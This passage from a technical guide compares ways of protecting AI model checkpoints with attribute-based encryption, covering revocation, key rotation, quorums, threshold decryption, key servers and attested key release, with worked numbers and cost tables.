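| Remove one attribute and keep the rest | The evaluator loses high clearance but stays in the job | Copies made while they had the clearance |
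| Recover from a stolen key | A thief takes a laptop with an attribute key on it | Copies the thief made, or can still make from files already downloaded |

In the last three rows, copying limits how far access can be withdrawn. Changing keys or headers has no effect on decrypted weights that someone has already saved. It also doesn't stop them from decrypting a saved copy of the encrypted file if they also saved its data key or a header that their attribute key opens.

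Someone who saved only the data key still needs the encrypted file. The laboratory can shut them out by re-encrypting the checkpoint under a new data key and deleting every copy of the old version, but this fails if even one backup is missed.

### Expiry dates and periodic reissue

Bethencourt and colleagues propose putting an expiry date in each attribute key, so that the key cannot decrypt artifacts encrypted after that date. If keys expire monthly and the evaluator leaves on 3 March, the authority issues April keys to everyone else, and the evaluator cannot open anything encrypted after 31 March.

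The leaver's key still opens older files. To prevent this, the laboratory has to rewrap the old headers by decrypting each data key and encrypting it again under a policy with a later date.

*Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (Chiu, 2026) tests a design in which every policy requires an attribute for the current period, such as "epoch: 7". When the period ends, the authority gives "epoch: 8" to everyone still entitled to access, and a service rewraps all the headers under the new epoch, leaving the large encrypted files unchanged.

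Chiu measured the cost on a laptop with 200 protected files over three minutes:

| When the service rewraps the headers | Rewraps | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Once a minute | 600 | 129 seconds |
| Every ten seconds | 3,600 | 775 seconds |
| After each of about 30 revocations | About 6,000 | 1,292 seconds |

Each rewrap took about 0.2 seconds. With ten-second periods, the rewrapping needed to cover three minutes took more than twelve minutes, so a single process could not have kept up.

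Rewrapping keys on a fixed schedule takes less work than rewrapping them after each revocation only if there are more revocations than scheduled rewraps. A laboratory with two departures a month would do less work by rewrapping after each departure than by rewrapping every week, and it would end each departing person's access sooner.

In a small case study, Chiu revoked the access of a contractor named Carl, who could open all 30 files before the revocation and none afterward. That result covers only newly published headers, which are all Chiu claims to protect. The design keeps old headers on a permanent ledger so that auditors can check them, and the data keys do not change. Carl's old attribute key should therefore still open the old headers and give him working data keys. A laboratory that wants to prevent this must be able to delete the old headers.

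Issuing a fresh key to every holder also becomes slow in very large systems, so some schemes instead have the authority publish a short update that holders combine with a long-term key. These schemes place the holders at the ends of a binary tree and publish one update for each branch that contains no revoked holder. If one of 256 holders is revoked, eight updates cover the rest. Li and colleagues object that revoked holders keep their access until the next update and that every remaining holder has to keep fetching updates.

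### Version numbers on attributes

If the evaluator loses high clearance but keeps their job, the authority can issue a new key for {role: evaluator, clearance: low}. The old key still contains "clearance: high", so the laboratory also has to make that attribute obsolete.

It can do this by adding a version number:

1. The authority raises the version of "clearance: high" from 1 to 2.
2. It issues new keys to everyone who still has high clearance.
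3. Encrypting jobs start to require version 2 in their policies.
4. The laboratory rewraps old headers that mention high clearance, if it wants to protect those files too.

People without high clearance keep their existing keys. If 60 of 200 key holders have high clearance, issuing their new keys takes about 42 seconds at the speed of Cloudflare's benchmark.

The policy should require version 2 or later, using the same bit comparison as for dates. A person with a version 2 key can then open files that require version 1 or later, which lets the laboratory postpone step 4. If the policy required an exact version, everyone would have to keep their old keys to read old files.

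Versioning an attribute takes a lot of work when many people share it. Li and colleagues criticize schemes that revoke a user by changing attributes for this reason, since one person's departure forces changes on everyone else who has those attributes.

### Lists of revoked keys

The policy can name the keys it excludes. This works best if every attribute key contains a serial number, such as "key: 5031". After the evaluator leaves, new files use the policy:

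((role: evaluator AND clearance: high) OR role: custodian) AND key: not 5031

The laboratory can exclude a key by its serial number, and nobody else needs a new key. A serial number is better than a staff number here because it also covers a stolen laptop or a change of clearance, where the same person can use a replacement key with a different serial number.

The scheme must support NOT in Cloudflare's sense, in which a key with no serial number fails the policy. The laboratory therefore has to put serial numbers in keys from the beginning.

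The list of excluded keys makes every new header longer. In Cloudflare's benchmark, each condition adds about 390 bytes to the header and 7 milliseconds to encryption, so excluding 50 keys would add roughly 20 kB and a third of a second. Each entry also adds a pairing to decryption because it repeats the label "key". Giving keys yearly expiry dates keeps the list short, since the laboratory can remove expired keys from it.

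Anyone who finds a file can read the list. Serial numbers reveal less than names, but Li and colleagues warn that an observer may still be able to link entries to particular users. Files encrypted before a user left lack the new condition, so that user can open them until the laboratory rewraps the files' headers.

### A server that takes part in every decryption

The laboratory can use Green and colleagues' outsourcing method, which they designed for slow devices, so that the evaluator never has a complete key. In the version for Waters's scheme, the authority makes an ordinary attribute key, picks a random number z, and raises every part of the key to the power 1/z. It gives the result to a server and gives the evaluator only z.

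When the evaluator wants to open the checkpoint, the server runs the usual decryption steps with its version of the key. It gets e(g, g)^(αs/z), which is useless without z. The evaluator raises this to the power z to get the mask, e(g, g)^(αs).

To revoke the evaluator's access, the server deletes its half of the evaluator's key. Access ends at the next request, even for old files and for headers the evaluator copied long ago. No other method here achieves this without changing the stored files. However, the evaluator can still use any data keys they have already recovered.

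The server does little work for each decryption. In Chiu's tests, a helper server meant only to save time took about 11 milliseconds per decryption. But nobody can decrypt anything while the server is down, so the laboratory loses one of the main advantages of CP-ABE. Someone who has left can also reassemble the whole key with help from a person who runs the server.

### Updating headers without decrypting them

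Rewrapping normally requires a machine that can open every header, which makes that machine a valuable target. In *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption*, Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters (2012) showed how an untrusted storage server could tighten a policy using only public information. They combined this with key updates for the remaining holders, so that a revoked user loses access to both old and new data.

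The checkpoint's header can illustrate the idea. Its shares modulo 17 are 11, 13 and 7, and the secret is 7. The storage server wants to add the condition "AND period: April". It picks a random number, here 5, makes it the share for the new condition, and subtracts 5 times the first entry of each existing matrix row from that row's share:

| Row | First entry | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
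| role: evaluator | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| clearance: high | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| role: custodian | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| period: April | New row | None | 5 |

An evaluator with all three attributes gets 6 + 13 + 5 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. A custodian gets 2 + 5 = 7. Anyone without "period: April" is missing the share 5. The server makes these changes in the exponents by multiplying by powers of the public value g^a, so it never learns the shares or the secret.

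This method can only add conditions, so the header grows with every update. It also conflicts with protection against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Cloudflare's library, CIRCL, adds a tag that makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the header, and a storage server cannot compute a new tag. A laboratory that uses CIRCL therefore has to decrypt its headers to rewrap them.

Proxy re-encryption gives the server a conversion key that lets it change a header from one version of an attribute to the next without seeing the data key. The policy does not have to grow, but someone has to create a conversion key for each change.

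Li and colleagues extend FABEO using the first approach, adding conditions. The file's owner sends the storage server values for the extra conditions, the server updates the ciphertext, and a checksum lets readers detect a faulty update. They report that revocation is at least 89% faster and ciphertexts are 83% smaller than with RFAME-DI, a similar scheme from 2023. They tested policies of 10 to 100 attributes joined by AND, and doubled the length of each policy when they revoked access.

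The paper's security argument depends on the server never giving a revoked user the original ciphertext. An update can also affect other people's access, and the paper leaves removing one user from one file for future work.

The update formula appears to have a gap. For each existing row, the server has to multiply by H(x)^w, where w is a random number known only to the owner. The owner does not send this value for existing attributes, and sending it would be unsafe because anyone who had it could remove the mask from that row of the original ciphertext. A laboratory should ask a cryptographer to resolve this before using the scheme.

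### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who must be online | What grows | When a leaver loses access to new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | The authority and all holders, once per period | Keys issued, with holders and periods | When their key expires |
| Attribute versions | The authority and everyone who keeps the attribute, at each removal | Keys issued, with removals | When encrypting jobs require the new version |
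| Revocation list | Encrypting jobs, to fetch the current list | Every new header, with the length of the list | When encrypting jobs have the new list |
| Server-aided decryption | The server, at every decryption | Server keys, with holders | At their next request |
| Header update | The storage server, at each change, and the authority if holders need a new attribute | Work, with the number of stored files | Only if combined with another method |

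A header update mainly protects old files, and the laboratory can combine it with any of the first three methods. For a laboratory with a few hundred holders and a few departures a month, expiry dates together with version numbers are probably the simplest choice. The expiry date limits the damage if somebody forgets to process a departure, and the version number lets the laboratory withdraw access before that date.

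### One departure in numbers

Suppose the laboratory has 200 key holders and 400 artifacts of 1 TB each, and a holder who could open all of the artifacts leaves. The table uses the worst-case TKN20 benchmarks and the AES-GCM speeds from earlier sections.

| Action | Calculation | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Issue new keys to everyone who remains | 199 × 0.701 s | About 140 seconds |
| Encrypt every data key under the new policy | 400 × 0.364 s | About 146 seconds |
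| Decrypt and re-encrypt every artifact | 400 × (176 s + 146 s) | About 36 hours |

Opening the old headers before rewrapping adds only 12 seconds, so the first two actions take about five minutes. The third has to move 400 TB out of storage and back. On a single 10-gigabit-per-second link, that takes almost four days, even if the machine downloads one file while uploading another.

The five-minute option protects new artifacts completely. It protects old artifacts only if the leaver saved neither the data keys nor the headers. All 400 headers take up less than 8 MB, so the leaver could have copied them in seconds on their last day. The leaver's old attribute key can decrypt these copies on any computer to recover the 400 data keys, which take up 12.8 kB.

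The leaver would then need the encrypted artifacts, which rewrapping has not changed. The leaver could get these from a misconfigured backup or an accomplice with storage access. CP-ABE would offer no further protection, even though the laboratory encrypted the files so that stray copies would be harmless.

Re-encrypting the artifacts under new data keys closes this route for files the leaver never downloaded. The laboratory does not have to re-encrypt all 400. It can start with the final weights and the most sensitive datasets, delete old checkpoints that nobody needs, and leave the rest with new headers. If the download logs are reliable, the laboratory can use them to identify files the leaver has already downloaded. Re-encrypting those files protects nothing, so the laboratory should treat them as exposed.

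A machine that rewraps 400 headers needs either attribute keys that satisfy all 400 policies or the master secret key, so it can decrypt every one of those files. The laboratory should protect this machine as strongly as it protects the key authority, allow it network access only to storage, and erase its keys when it finishes. The laboratory must also sign a new manifest for every file, because the old one contains a hash of the old header.

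### How Cloudflare rotates its keys

Cloudflare can replace its master key pair without interrupting service. Ladd and colleagues describe the process:

1. The key authority generates a new master key pair.
2. Each machine receives an attribute key from the new generation and keeps its old one for the time being.
3. The authority re-encrypts the existing policy keys under the new master public key.
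4. Cloudflare phases out the old generation, using logs that show which generation each part of the system holds and uses.

The overlap matters because machines do not all receive new keys and new data at the same time. A machine with both generations of keys can open a policy key whether or not the authority has re-encrypted it.

Policy keys make step 3 much faster. If 100,000 customers share 500 policies, the authority re-encrypts 500 items, which takes about three minutes at the benchmark speed. Re-encrypting a separate CP-ABE ciphertext for every customer would take about ten hours.

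The rotation does not change the policy keys, so an intruder who has already decrypted one can keep using it on new uploads until Cloudflare replaces it.

Changing one attribute of a data centre takes three steps. Suppose a site loses a security certification and has to go from "security: high" to "security: standard":

1. Cloudflare removes the site's "security" label from the table that other sites use for forwarding, so they stop sending it requests that depend on the label.
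2. The authority issues the site's machines new keys with the new value.
3. Cloudflare adds the new value to the forwarding table.

Visitors should not notice the change, because the site forwards any request it cannot handle in the meantime. Ladd and colleagues still call the process difficult at scale and recommend doing it in stages.

None of the three steps disables the old key. If a copy remains with an intruder or in a faulty backup, it still contains "security: high" and opens everything it opened before. The process therefore ends with rotating the master key. Once Cloudflare has re-encrypted the policy keys and deleted the old versions, the old attribute key no longer opens anything.

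A laboratory needs the same final step when an evaluator changes clearance. Until it takes that step, the evaluator can use both the old key and the new one, so someone who moves from run 7 to run 8 can read both projects.

### A study of what changes cost

Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016) gave the most detailed warning about this overhead in *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*. They observed that most research on encrypted access control assumed that policies rarely change, and they measured what happens when policies do change.

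They did not test attribute-based encryption. They built a simpler system based on roles, in one version with identity-based encryption and in another with ordinary public-key encryption. They argued that its costs would be a lower limit for more complex schemes. Each user has a key that unlocks the keys for their roles, a role key unlocks file keys, and a file key decrypts the file. To remove one user from a role, an administrator has to:

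- create a new role key and encrypt it for every remaining member
- encrypt the existing file keys again under the new role key
- create a new key for each file the role can open, and encrypt it for every role with access

The files themselves wait. The next person to edit a file encrypts it with the new key, an approach called lazy re-encryption.

The study simulated this system on six real sets of access rules, running 100 simulated months for each:

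| Dataset | Users | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Domino server | 79 | 20 | 231 |
| Cisco firewalls ("emea") | 35 | 34 | 3,046 |
| Network access, first set | 365 | 60 | 709 |
| Network access, second set | 325 | 10 | 590 |
| US veterans' healthcare | 46 | 13 | 46 |
| University | 493 | 16 | 56 |

Administrators made between about 0.6 and 2.2 changes a day, and up to 30% of these were removals. Removing a user from a role took hundreds or thousands of encryptions on average, while withdrawing a permission from a role took only a few. The two versions of the system had similar overhead.

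The number of files matters as much as the number of people when access is withdrawn. In the "emea" data, no role has more than two members, but one role has 554 permissions. Under Garrison and colleagues' formula, removing one of 200 members from a laboratory role that can open 400 files, each shared with one other role, would take about 1,400 encryptions.

They concluded that the overhead was "likely prohibitive", but their own timings make that hard to accept for a laboratory. A removal usually took more than 2 seconds of computation on a modern workstation, and often more than 20 seconds for some datasets. They concede that this is not enormous, but point out that it excludes communication, storage and the problem of people using files while the keys change. Those additional burdens could be serious for a company whose staff edit shared documents all day, but they matter less for checkpoints,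 which nobody edits.

CP-ABE also needs fewer operations than the role-based system because one header can admit several roles through OR. Handling the same departure takes about 600 operations, although each is slower. The claim that simpler encryption sets a lower limit therefore does not hold for every workload.

The study's point about data keys is harder to answer. Its system already gives each file its own symmetric data key. Proxy re-encryption can update the small ciphertexts that carry those keys, but a user may have saved the keys. Garrison and colleagues thought it unreasonable to assume that users had not. The schemes by Li and colleagues and by Chiu reduce the work of updating the small ciphertexts but do not solve this problem.

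Lazy re-encryption waits until someone edits a file before encrypting it under a new key. A laboratory's finished checkpoints never change, so they would stay encrypted under the old data key indefinitely. Re-encrypting immediately avoids this, but in the simulations it raised the total number of file encryptions by 63% for "emea", 12% for the second network dataset and less than 1% for the university.

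The study mentions that key-homomorphic pseudorandom functions would let a storage server change the data key without decrypting the file. In 2016, this technique needed at least as much computation as public-key encryption. If each 32-byte block took 0.2 milliseconds, the study's figure for one basic elliptic-curve operation, a single processor core would need about 72 days to process a 1 TB checkpoint.

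### A checklist for departures

The order of these steps matters, because the leaver can go on copying headers until the laboratory closes their storage account.

1. Close the leaver's accounts for storage, training machines and the staff directory.
2. Collect their devices and hardware tokens, and list every automated job that uses a key they created, because those keys will keep working too.
3. Mark their attributes as withdrawn so that the authority does not renew the key.
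4. Raise the versions of those attributes, or create a new master key pair, and issue keys to the people and jobs that remain.
5. Switch every encrypting job to the new policy or public parameters. One forgotten job will keep producing files that the leaver can read.
6. Rewrap the old headers and delete the previous ones, including those in backups and in storage systems that keep earlier versions of files.
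7. Use the download logs to decide which artifacts are already exposed and which to re-encrypt with new data keys.
8. Replace any secrets the leaver shared with other people, such as the common ML-KEM key if the laboratory uses one.
9. Test the result with a key that has the leaver's old attributes and version. It should fail on a new file and on a rewrapped one, and a current evaluator's key should open both.

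If a thief has the attribute key, the laboratory follows the same steps but also gives the rightful holder a replacement. If the thief has the master secret key, new versions are useless because the thief can issue keys for them, so the laboratory needs a new master key pair and new headers for everything. It should assume that the thief can read every file they have already copied.

### Signs that revocation has failed

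Some failures are visible in the laboratory's own records:

- A file saved after the departure has a header with the old version or the old public parameters.
- The logs show a machine using a key from a retired generation.
- The test key opens a file that it should not.
- A search of the backups finds headers from before the change.
- Several evaluators report that their keys have stopped working, and somebody restores the old headers to help them.
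- The leaver's account, or a job they set up, requests encrypted files.

The most serious failure may leave no trace, because someone with an old attribute key and copies of the header and file can decrypt the checkpoint on their own computer without contacting the laboratory. A lack of suspicious log entries is therefore weak evidence that revocation worked. Trying the test key on the files still in storage gives better evidence about those files, but no test can cover copies that have left storage.

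## Choosing between policy encryption, a quorum and a key server

CP-ABE lets any one qualified person open a file, and unqualified people can't open it by working together. A quorum requires a large enough group of share holders to open the file. A laboratory can also keep its data keys on a server that checks every request, or combine these methods.

### Two attributes or two people

Suppose the laboratory wants to protect a checkpoint with the rule "2 of evaluator, clearance, custodian". If the rule is written as a threshold gate in a CP-ABE policy, any person whose attribute key contains at least two of "role: evaluator", "clearance: high" and "role: custodian" can decrypt the checkpoint.

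As a quorum, the same rule gives three people one share of a key each, and any two of them together can use the key. For example, the shares might go to the low-clearance evaluator, the high-clearance engineer and the custodian.

| Who tries to open the checkpoint | Threshold gate | Quorum |
|---|---|---|
| High-clearance evaluator, alone | Succeeds with two attributes | Fails, having no share |
| Low-clearance evaluator, alone | Fails with one attribute | Fails with one share |
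| Low-clearance evaluator and high-clearance engineer, together | Fail | Succeed |
| Custodian and high-clearance engineer, together | Fail | Succeed |

A quorum and a CP-ABE policy can split a secret with the same arithmetic. In the earlier examples, Shamir's scheme and a 2-of-3 gate both split the secret 7 modulo 11 into the shares 10, 2 and 5. Each person in a quorum has one of these numbers and can pass it on, whereas CP-ABE hides the numbers in the exponents of the key header. The personal random number in each attribute key then prevents two people from combining what they extract.

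A CP-ABE policy cannot require two evaluators to agree. Writing "role: evaluator AND role: evaluator" has no effect, because a single evaluator's key satisfies both conditions. The laboratory could split the data key into two parts and encrypt one for evaluators and the other for custodians. Opening both parts would usually take two people, but someone who moved from one job to the other and kept both attribute keys could do it alone. To require two people reliably, the laboratory would need to assign each part to a different named person.

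### Rebuilding a key or decrypting without it

The simplest quorum splits the data key itself. When the training job saves a checkpoint, it could use Shamir's scheme to split the key into five shares and encrypt each share to one officer's public key. With X25519, the five encrypted shares take 400 bytes. To open the checkpoint, three officers decrypt their shares and send them to one machine, which rebuilds the data key.

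That machine then has the whole key. If it belongs to the evaluator who asked for the checkpoint, the evaluator can save the 32 bytes and decrypt the checkpoint later without the officers. If the laboratory has instead split a single wrapping key that protects the data keys of 1,000 checkpoints, one rebuild exposes them all.

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding a long-term key. The officers have one public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and each officer holds a share of the matching private key. To decrypt a ciphertext, each officer applies their share to it and returns a partial result. The partial results combine to give the message without the whole private key ever existing on any machine.

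The same numbers illustrate this for a quorum of two officers out of three. The private key is 7, the officers' shares are 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11, and the public key is g^7. To wrap a data key, the training job picks a random number, here 4, publishes g^4, and masks the data key with (g^7)^4 = g^28, which equals g^6 because exponents are reduced modulo 11.

1. Officer 1 raises g^4 to the power 10, which gives g^40, or g^7.
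2. Officer 2 raises g^4 to the power 2, which gives g^8.
3. The evaluator's software squares officer 1's result and divides it by officer 2's. This gives g^(14 − 8) = g^6, the mask.

The weights in step 3 recover the secret from these two shares, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The evaluator now has the mask for one checkpoint. Each checkpoint has a different random number, so the evaluator needs two officers again to open another.

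The evaluator still receives this checkpoint's data key. Threshold decryption works without rebuilding the officers' private key, but it cannot control what the evaluator does with the data key.

Officers also need to know what they are decrypting. A dishonest evaluator could ask for a harmless checkpoint but send the value g^4 from a sensitive one. The evaluator could also disguise the value by raising it to a secret power and reversing that step afterwards. Each officer's software should therefore refuse any value that does not match the signed manifest of the file named in the request.

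### Comparing CP-ABE with a quorum

In the table, n is the number of share holders and t is the number who must act together.

| | CP-ABE | Shamir sharing | Threshold decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act alone | Anyone whose key satisfies the policy | Nobody, until someone rebuilds the key | Nobody |
| Theft by one insider | Every file the insider's key opens | Needs t − 1 accomplices or the machine that rebuilds the key | Needs t − 1 accomplices, except for files already released to the insider |
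| Central trust | The key authority | Whoever splits the key | None, if the officers create the key jointly |
| Practical number of holders | Hundreds | A handful | A handful |
| Offline use | One person with the file and a key | t people who can exchange shares | t people who can exchange partial results |
| Adding a person | One new attribute key | A new share of every split key | One new share |
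| Removing a person | New keys, policies or headers | New shares of every split key | New shares for those who remain |
| Record of each use | None | Only if the holders keep one | Each officer's device can record each request |
| Lost keys | The authority issues a replacement | Harmless until more than n − t shares are missing | Harmless until more than n − t shares are missing |
| Secrecy | Computational | Information-theoretic | Computational |

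A quorum mainly protects against a single dishonest or careless person. Suppose 40 people have attribute keys that open a checkpoint, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, a thief has about a 33% chance of getting at least one key. With a 3-of-5 quorum of officers and the same risk per person, the chance that a thief gets three shares is about one in 100,000. Real thefts are not independent, because a phishing campaign or a flaw in a standard laptop can affect several officers. The quorum is still much harder to defeat, provided the officers do not all use the same equipment.

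Adding holders weakens a quorum unless the threshold also rises. Five officers can form 10 different groups of three, while 200 staff can form more than 1.3 million. A quorum therefore cannot replace CP-ABE for a large group of readers.

The opposite risk is losing so many shares that the key can't be recovered. If each of five officers has a 5% chance of losing their share before anyone notices, this happens about 0.1% of the time with a 3-of-5 key, and 23% of the time if all five shares are required. A laboratory should test each share regularly and replace lost ones while enough others still work to recover the key.

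Removing an officer from a threshold key is easier than revoking an attribute key, because the stored files do not change. Suppose three officers hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, which lie on the line 7 + 3x modulo 11, and the secret is 7. If officer 3 leaves, the other two can add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x, to get 7 + 8x. Their new shares are 4 and 1, and the secret is still 7. If officer 3 combines the old share, 5, with officer 1's new share, 4, the result is 9 instead of 7. Officers 1 and 2 must also erase their old shares, because officer 1's old 10 and officer 3's 5 still give 7.

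Shamir's scheme is the only one of the three whose secrecy does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so even a quantum computer cannot find the key from fewer than t shares. However, if the training job sends the shares encrypted under X25519, a thief who records them could decrypt them later with a quantum computer. Handing over the shares in person avoids this risk, but it is practical only for a backup key, not for hourly checkpoints. The checkpoint itself is encrypted with AES, so its secrecy still depends on the attacker having limited computing power.

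### A server that releases data keys

A key server can apply the checkpoint's policy without attribute-based encryption. When an evaluator signs in, the server looks up their current role and clearance and sends the data key if these satisfy the policy. The server can also check conditions that an attribute key cannot prove, such as whether the evaluator has an open task that needs this checkpoint.

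Unlike CP-ABE, a key server can count requests. If it releases at most 20 data keys a day to each person, the leaver in the earlier example would need 20 days to collect all 400, which gives the security team time to notice.

The CryptoTensors file format is designed to work with a key server, which Zhu and colleagues call a key broker. A master key encrypts the tensors' data keys. The file's policy uses Rego, a language for writing access rules, and has two parts. The program that loads the model checks the local part, and the broker checks the remote part before it releases a key. The broker also verifies the signature on the file's header, so an attacker cannot simply replace the policy with a more permissive one.

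CryptoTensors and CP-ABE both put the policy in the file, but they enforce it differently. In CP-ABE, the policy determines how the encryption software splits the secret, so a key that doesn't satisfy the policy cannot decrypt the file. CryptoTensors relies on the loading program and the broker to apply the policy. Anyone who has the master key can ignore it, and a user who controls the computer could change the loading program to skip the local checks.

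The format also accepts keys from a local file or a web address instead of a broker. These options are convenient, but a key in a local file opens the model without a fresh check. Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy and treat its protection as outside the scope of their paper, so a laboratory that adopts the format has to arrange that protection itself.

### Releasing a key only to approved hardware

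An ordinary key server checks who is requesting a key but not what their computer will do with it. Attested key release adds a check on the computer's software. The receiving processor hashes the software it is running and signs the hash with a key certified by its manufacturer. The server then compares the hash with those of approved software.

The Weight Custody Manifest applies this method to models that leave the developer's own servers. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in isolated hardware, released it as an open standard in 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the exchange:

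1. The protected program asks a key broker for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The processor produces signed evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a transport key for delivering the secret. The graphics processor (GPU) does the same if the developer requires it.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and confirms that the evidence is fresh.
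4. If everything matches the conditions that the developer signed, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying evidence from an earlier, legitimate launch. The transport key prevents the computer's administrator from reading the decryption key on its way into the protected program.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public version is a developer preview, and its test suite is much weaker evidence that the exchange works on real hardware. According to Help Net Security, all 91 tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. The quick-start demo runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows the code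 follows the protocol, but a laboratory still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

The design also fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from an approved processor. The attacker can then run any software and sign a statement that it is the approved program, and the broker cannot tell. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. A customer who keeps the machines in their own building has the time and privacy to attempt one. The broker can reduce the risk by accepting only listed machines, but this does not help if the attacker takes the key from one of them.

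NVIDIA recommends a similar arrangement. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model, and loads the keys and the release policy into an on-premises key server. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must refuse to release a key if any evidence fails to match. The system must also record each release without recording the keys, the weights or the users' prompts.

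Attestation identifies hardware and software, not people, so in the running example the server would still have to check that the user is an evaluator with high clearance. Unlike CP-ABE, attestation can let that evaluator work without ever having the data key or the weights, if the approved software lets people run the checkpoint but not export it. This protection depends on the approved software, and a debugging feature that copies memory to disk would defeat it.

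### Immediate withdrawal against outages

A key server can refuse the next request, so correcting a mistake in the staff directory takes effect immediately. The laboratory can also use the log to find which data keys the server released before the correction, and so which files to treat as exposed.

The log records key releases but not key uses, so an evaluator who saves a data key can use it again without creating another entry. With attested release, approved software can discard the key whenever it stops, so each restart requires a new release and creates a new entry.

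Withdrawing access from a program that is already running takes more work, because refusing further requests does not erase the key from the program's memory. The developer can write the approved software so that it requests renewed permission at fixed intervals and shuts down unless the server grants it. With a one-hour interval, a customer who loses permission has to stop within an hour, but a server outage of more than an hour stops every other customer too. A one-day interval would get the system through most outages, but it would also let a customer who has lost permission continue for up to a day.

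A key server outage also affects anyone who needs to start a program or open a file. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. A power failure could restart all the inference servers at once, and none of them could load its model until the key server was running again. With CP-ABE, each machine could start independently using its own attribute key. Running several copies of the key server reduces the risk, but gives an intruder more places to look for the keys.

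The server also has access to every data key, or has a master key that unlocks them. A CP-ABE authority can unlock every data key too but, unlike a key server, does not have to stay online where attackers can reach it. Secure hardware can stop an intruder from copying the server's master key, but an intruder who controls the server may still be able to request the release of data keys.

Cloudflare considered a central server for its customers' keys and rejected it. Ladd and colleagues give three reasons:

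- **Delay.** A data centre would have to contact the server before it could use a key, while a visitor waited for a website to load.
- **Fault tolerance.** Cloudflare's machines have local copies of the data they need and can answer visitors even if they lose contact with the central system. A key server would have removed this independence.
- **Denial of service.** An attacker could overload one central authority and so disrupt every site that relied on it.

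They also considered sending each key only to the data centres allowed to use it. That would have meant redesigning Cloudflare's distribution system, which assumes that every machine has the same data.

These reasons apply only partly to a laboratory. Delay is unimportant for files that take minutes to download. Fault tolerance matters for inference servers and for training jobs that have to restart at night, but much less for an evaluation that can wait until morning. An attacker can overload a public service more easily than a server on a private network, although an intruder inside that network could still try.

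A key server is also easier for staff to understand. Ladd and colleagues report that unfamiliar cryptography made reliability engineers nervous and delayed the launch, and that people sometimes blame the cryptography for faults elsewhere in a system. A laboratory may gain little from adding CP-ABE if it already runs a dependable key server and its files never leave its own network.

### Requiring both a policy and a quorum

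A laboratory can make the data key out of two parts so that nobody can open the file without both. For each checkpoint, the training job picks two random 32-byte values, A and B. It combines them with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the two values have different bits and a 0 wherever they match. An eight-bit example is:

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| A, which CP-ABE protects | 10110010 |
| B, which the quorum protects | 01100111 |
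| Data key | 11010101 |

Someone who has only A or only B learns nothing about the data key, because every possible key corresponds to some value of the other.

The job encrypts A under the checkpoint's policy and encrypts B to the public key of five officers, any three of whom can decrypt. Both steps use public information, so the job does not have to contact anyone. When the high-clearance evaluator wants to open the checkpoint:

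1. The evaluator sends the officers a signed request that names the file and gives a reason.
2. Three officers approve it, and their devices send partial results encrypted to the evaluator.
3. The evaluator's software combines the partial results to get B.
4. It uses the evaluator's attribute key to get A, then combines A and B to get the data key.

A thief who steals the evaluator's attribute key cannot open any new checkpoint without persuading three officers to recover B. Three dishonest officers can recover B on their own, but they still need A. A stolen master secret key reveals only A, so the thief would still need B.

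These benefits disappear if the same people control both parts. If one of the five officers is also a custodian, an attacker who compromises that person and two other officers can get both A and B. If the officers who protect B also share the CP-ABE master secret, any three of them could recover everything. The laboratory should choose officers whose attribute keys do not satisfy the policy, and have a separate group issue attribute keys.

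The quorum approves only the first opening, because the evaluator then has the data key. If the laboratory wants the quorum to approve every use, the approved software has to keep the data key inside protected hardware and discard it after each use.

### Letting either method open the file

The laboratory can instead wrap the same data key twice, once under a CP-ABE policy and once for a quorum, so that either route opens the file. This makes the file easier to recover, but an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two protections.

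In the running example, the policy lets one custodian open everything alone, and this arrangement can fix that. The laboratory can remove "OR role: custodian", leaving "role: evaluator AND clearance: high", and wrap a second copy of the data key for three custodians, any two of whom can decrypt it. Evaluators work as before, but two custodians must now cooperate to recover a file. Anyone who can break the CP-ABE part can still open the file without the custodians.

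A key server can also replace the officers in the two-part design. CP-ABE protects A, and the server releases B only to someone with current permission or to attested hardware. The server cannot decrypt the file because it lacks A, and the key authority cannot decrypt it because it lacks B. The laboratory can change one entry on the server to block a leaver who has not yet obtained B. However, nobody can open a new file offline or while the server is down.

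The hardware check could also happen earlier, when the key authority issues keys. The authority could issue an attribute key only to a machine that proves which software it runs, and the machine could then open files without contacting a server each time. Excalibur, a research system mentioned by Ladd and colleagues, used CP-ABE to let cloud customers choose which machines could open their data, but it was never widely deployed.

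### What an attacker must obtain

The table assumes that the attacker already has the encrypted checkpoint and its headers.

| Design | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|
| CP-ABE | One attribute key that satisfies the policy, or the master secret key |
| Shamir sharing, 3 of 5 | Three shares, or control of the machine that splits or rebuilds the key |
| Threshold decryption, 3 of 5 | Three shares, or three officers who approve a false request |
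| Key server | The server's keys, or the login of a person it currently trusts |
| Attested key release | The server's keys, a signing key from approved hardware, or a flaw in the approved software |
| CP-ABE and a quorum, both required | Everything needed to defeat CP-ABE and everything needed to defeat the quorum |
| CP-ABE or a quorum | Whatever is easier to obtain |
| CP-ABE and a key server, both required | An attribute key that satisfies the policy, and the server's part of the data key |

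Requiring more approvals before decryption does not protect a machine that has already opened the file with authorization. Attested hardware is the only method in the table designed to protect such a machine.

### Frequent checkpoints

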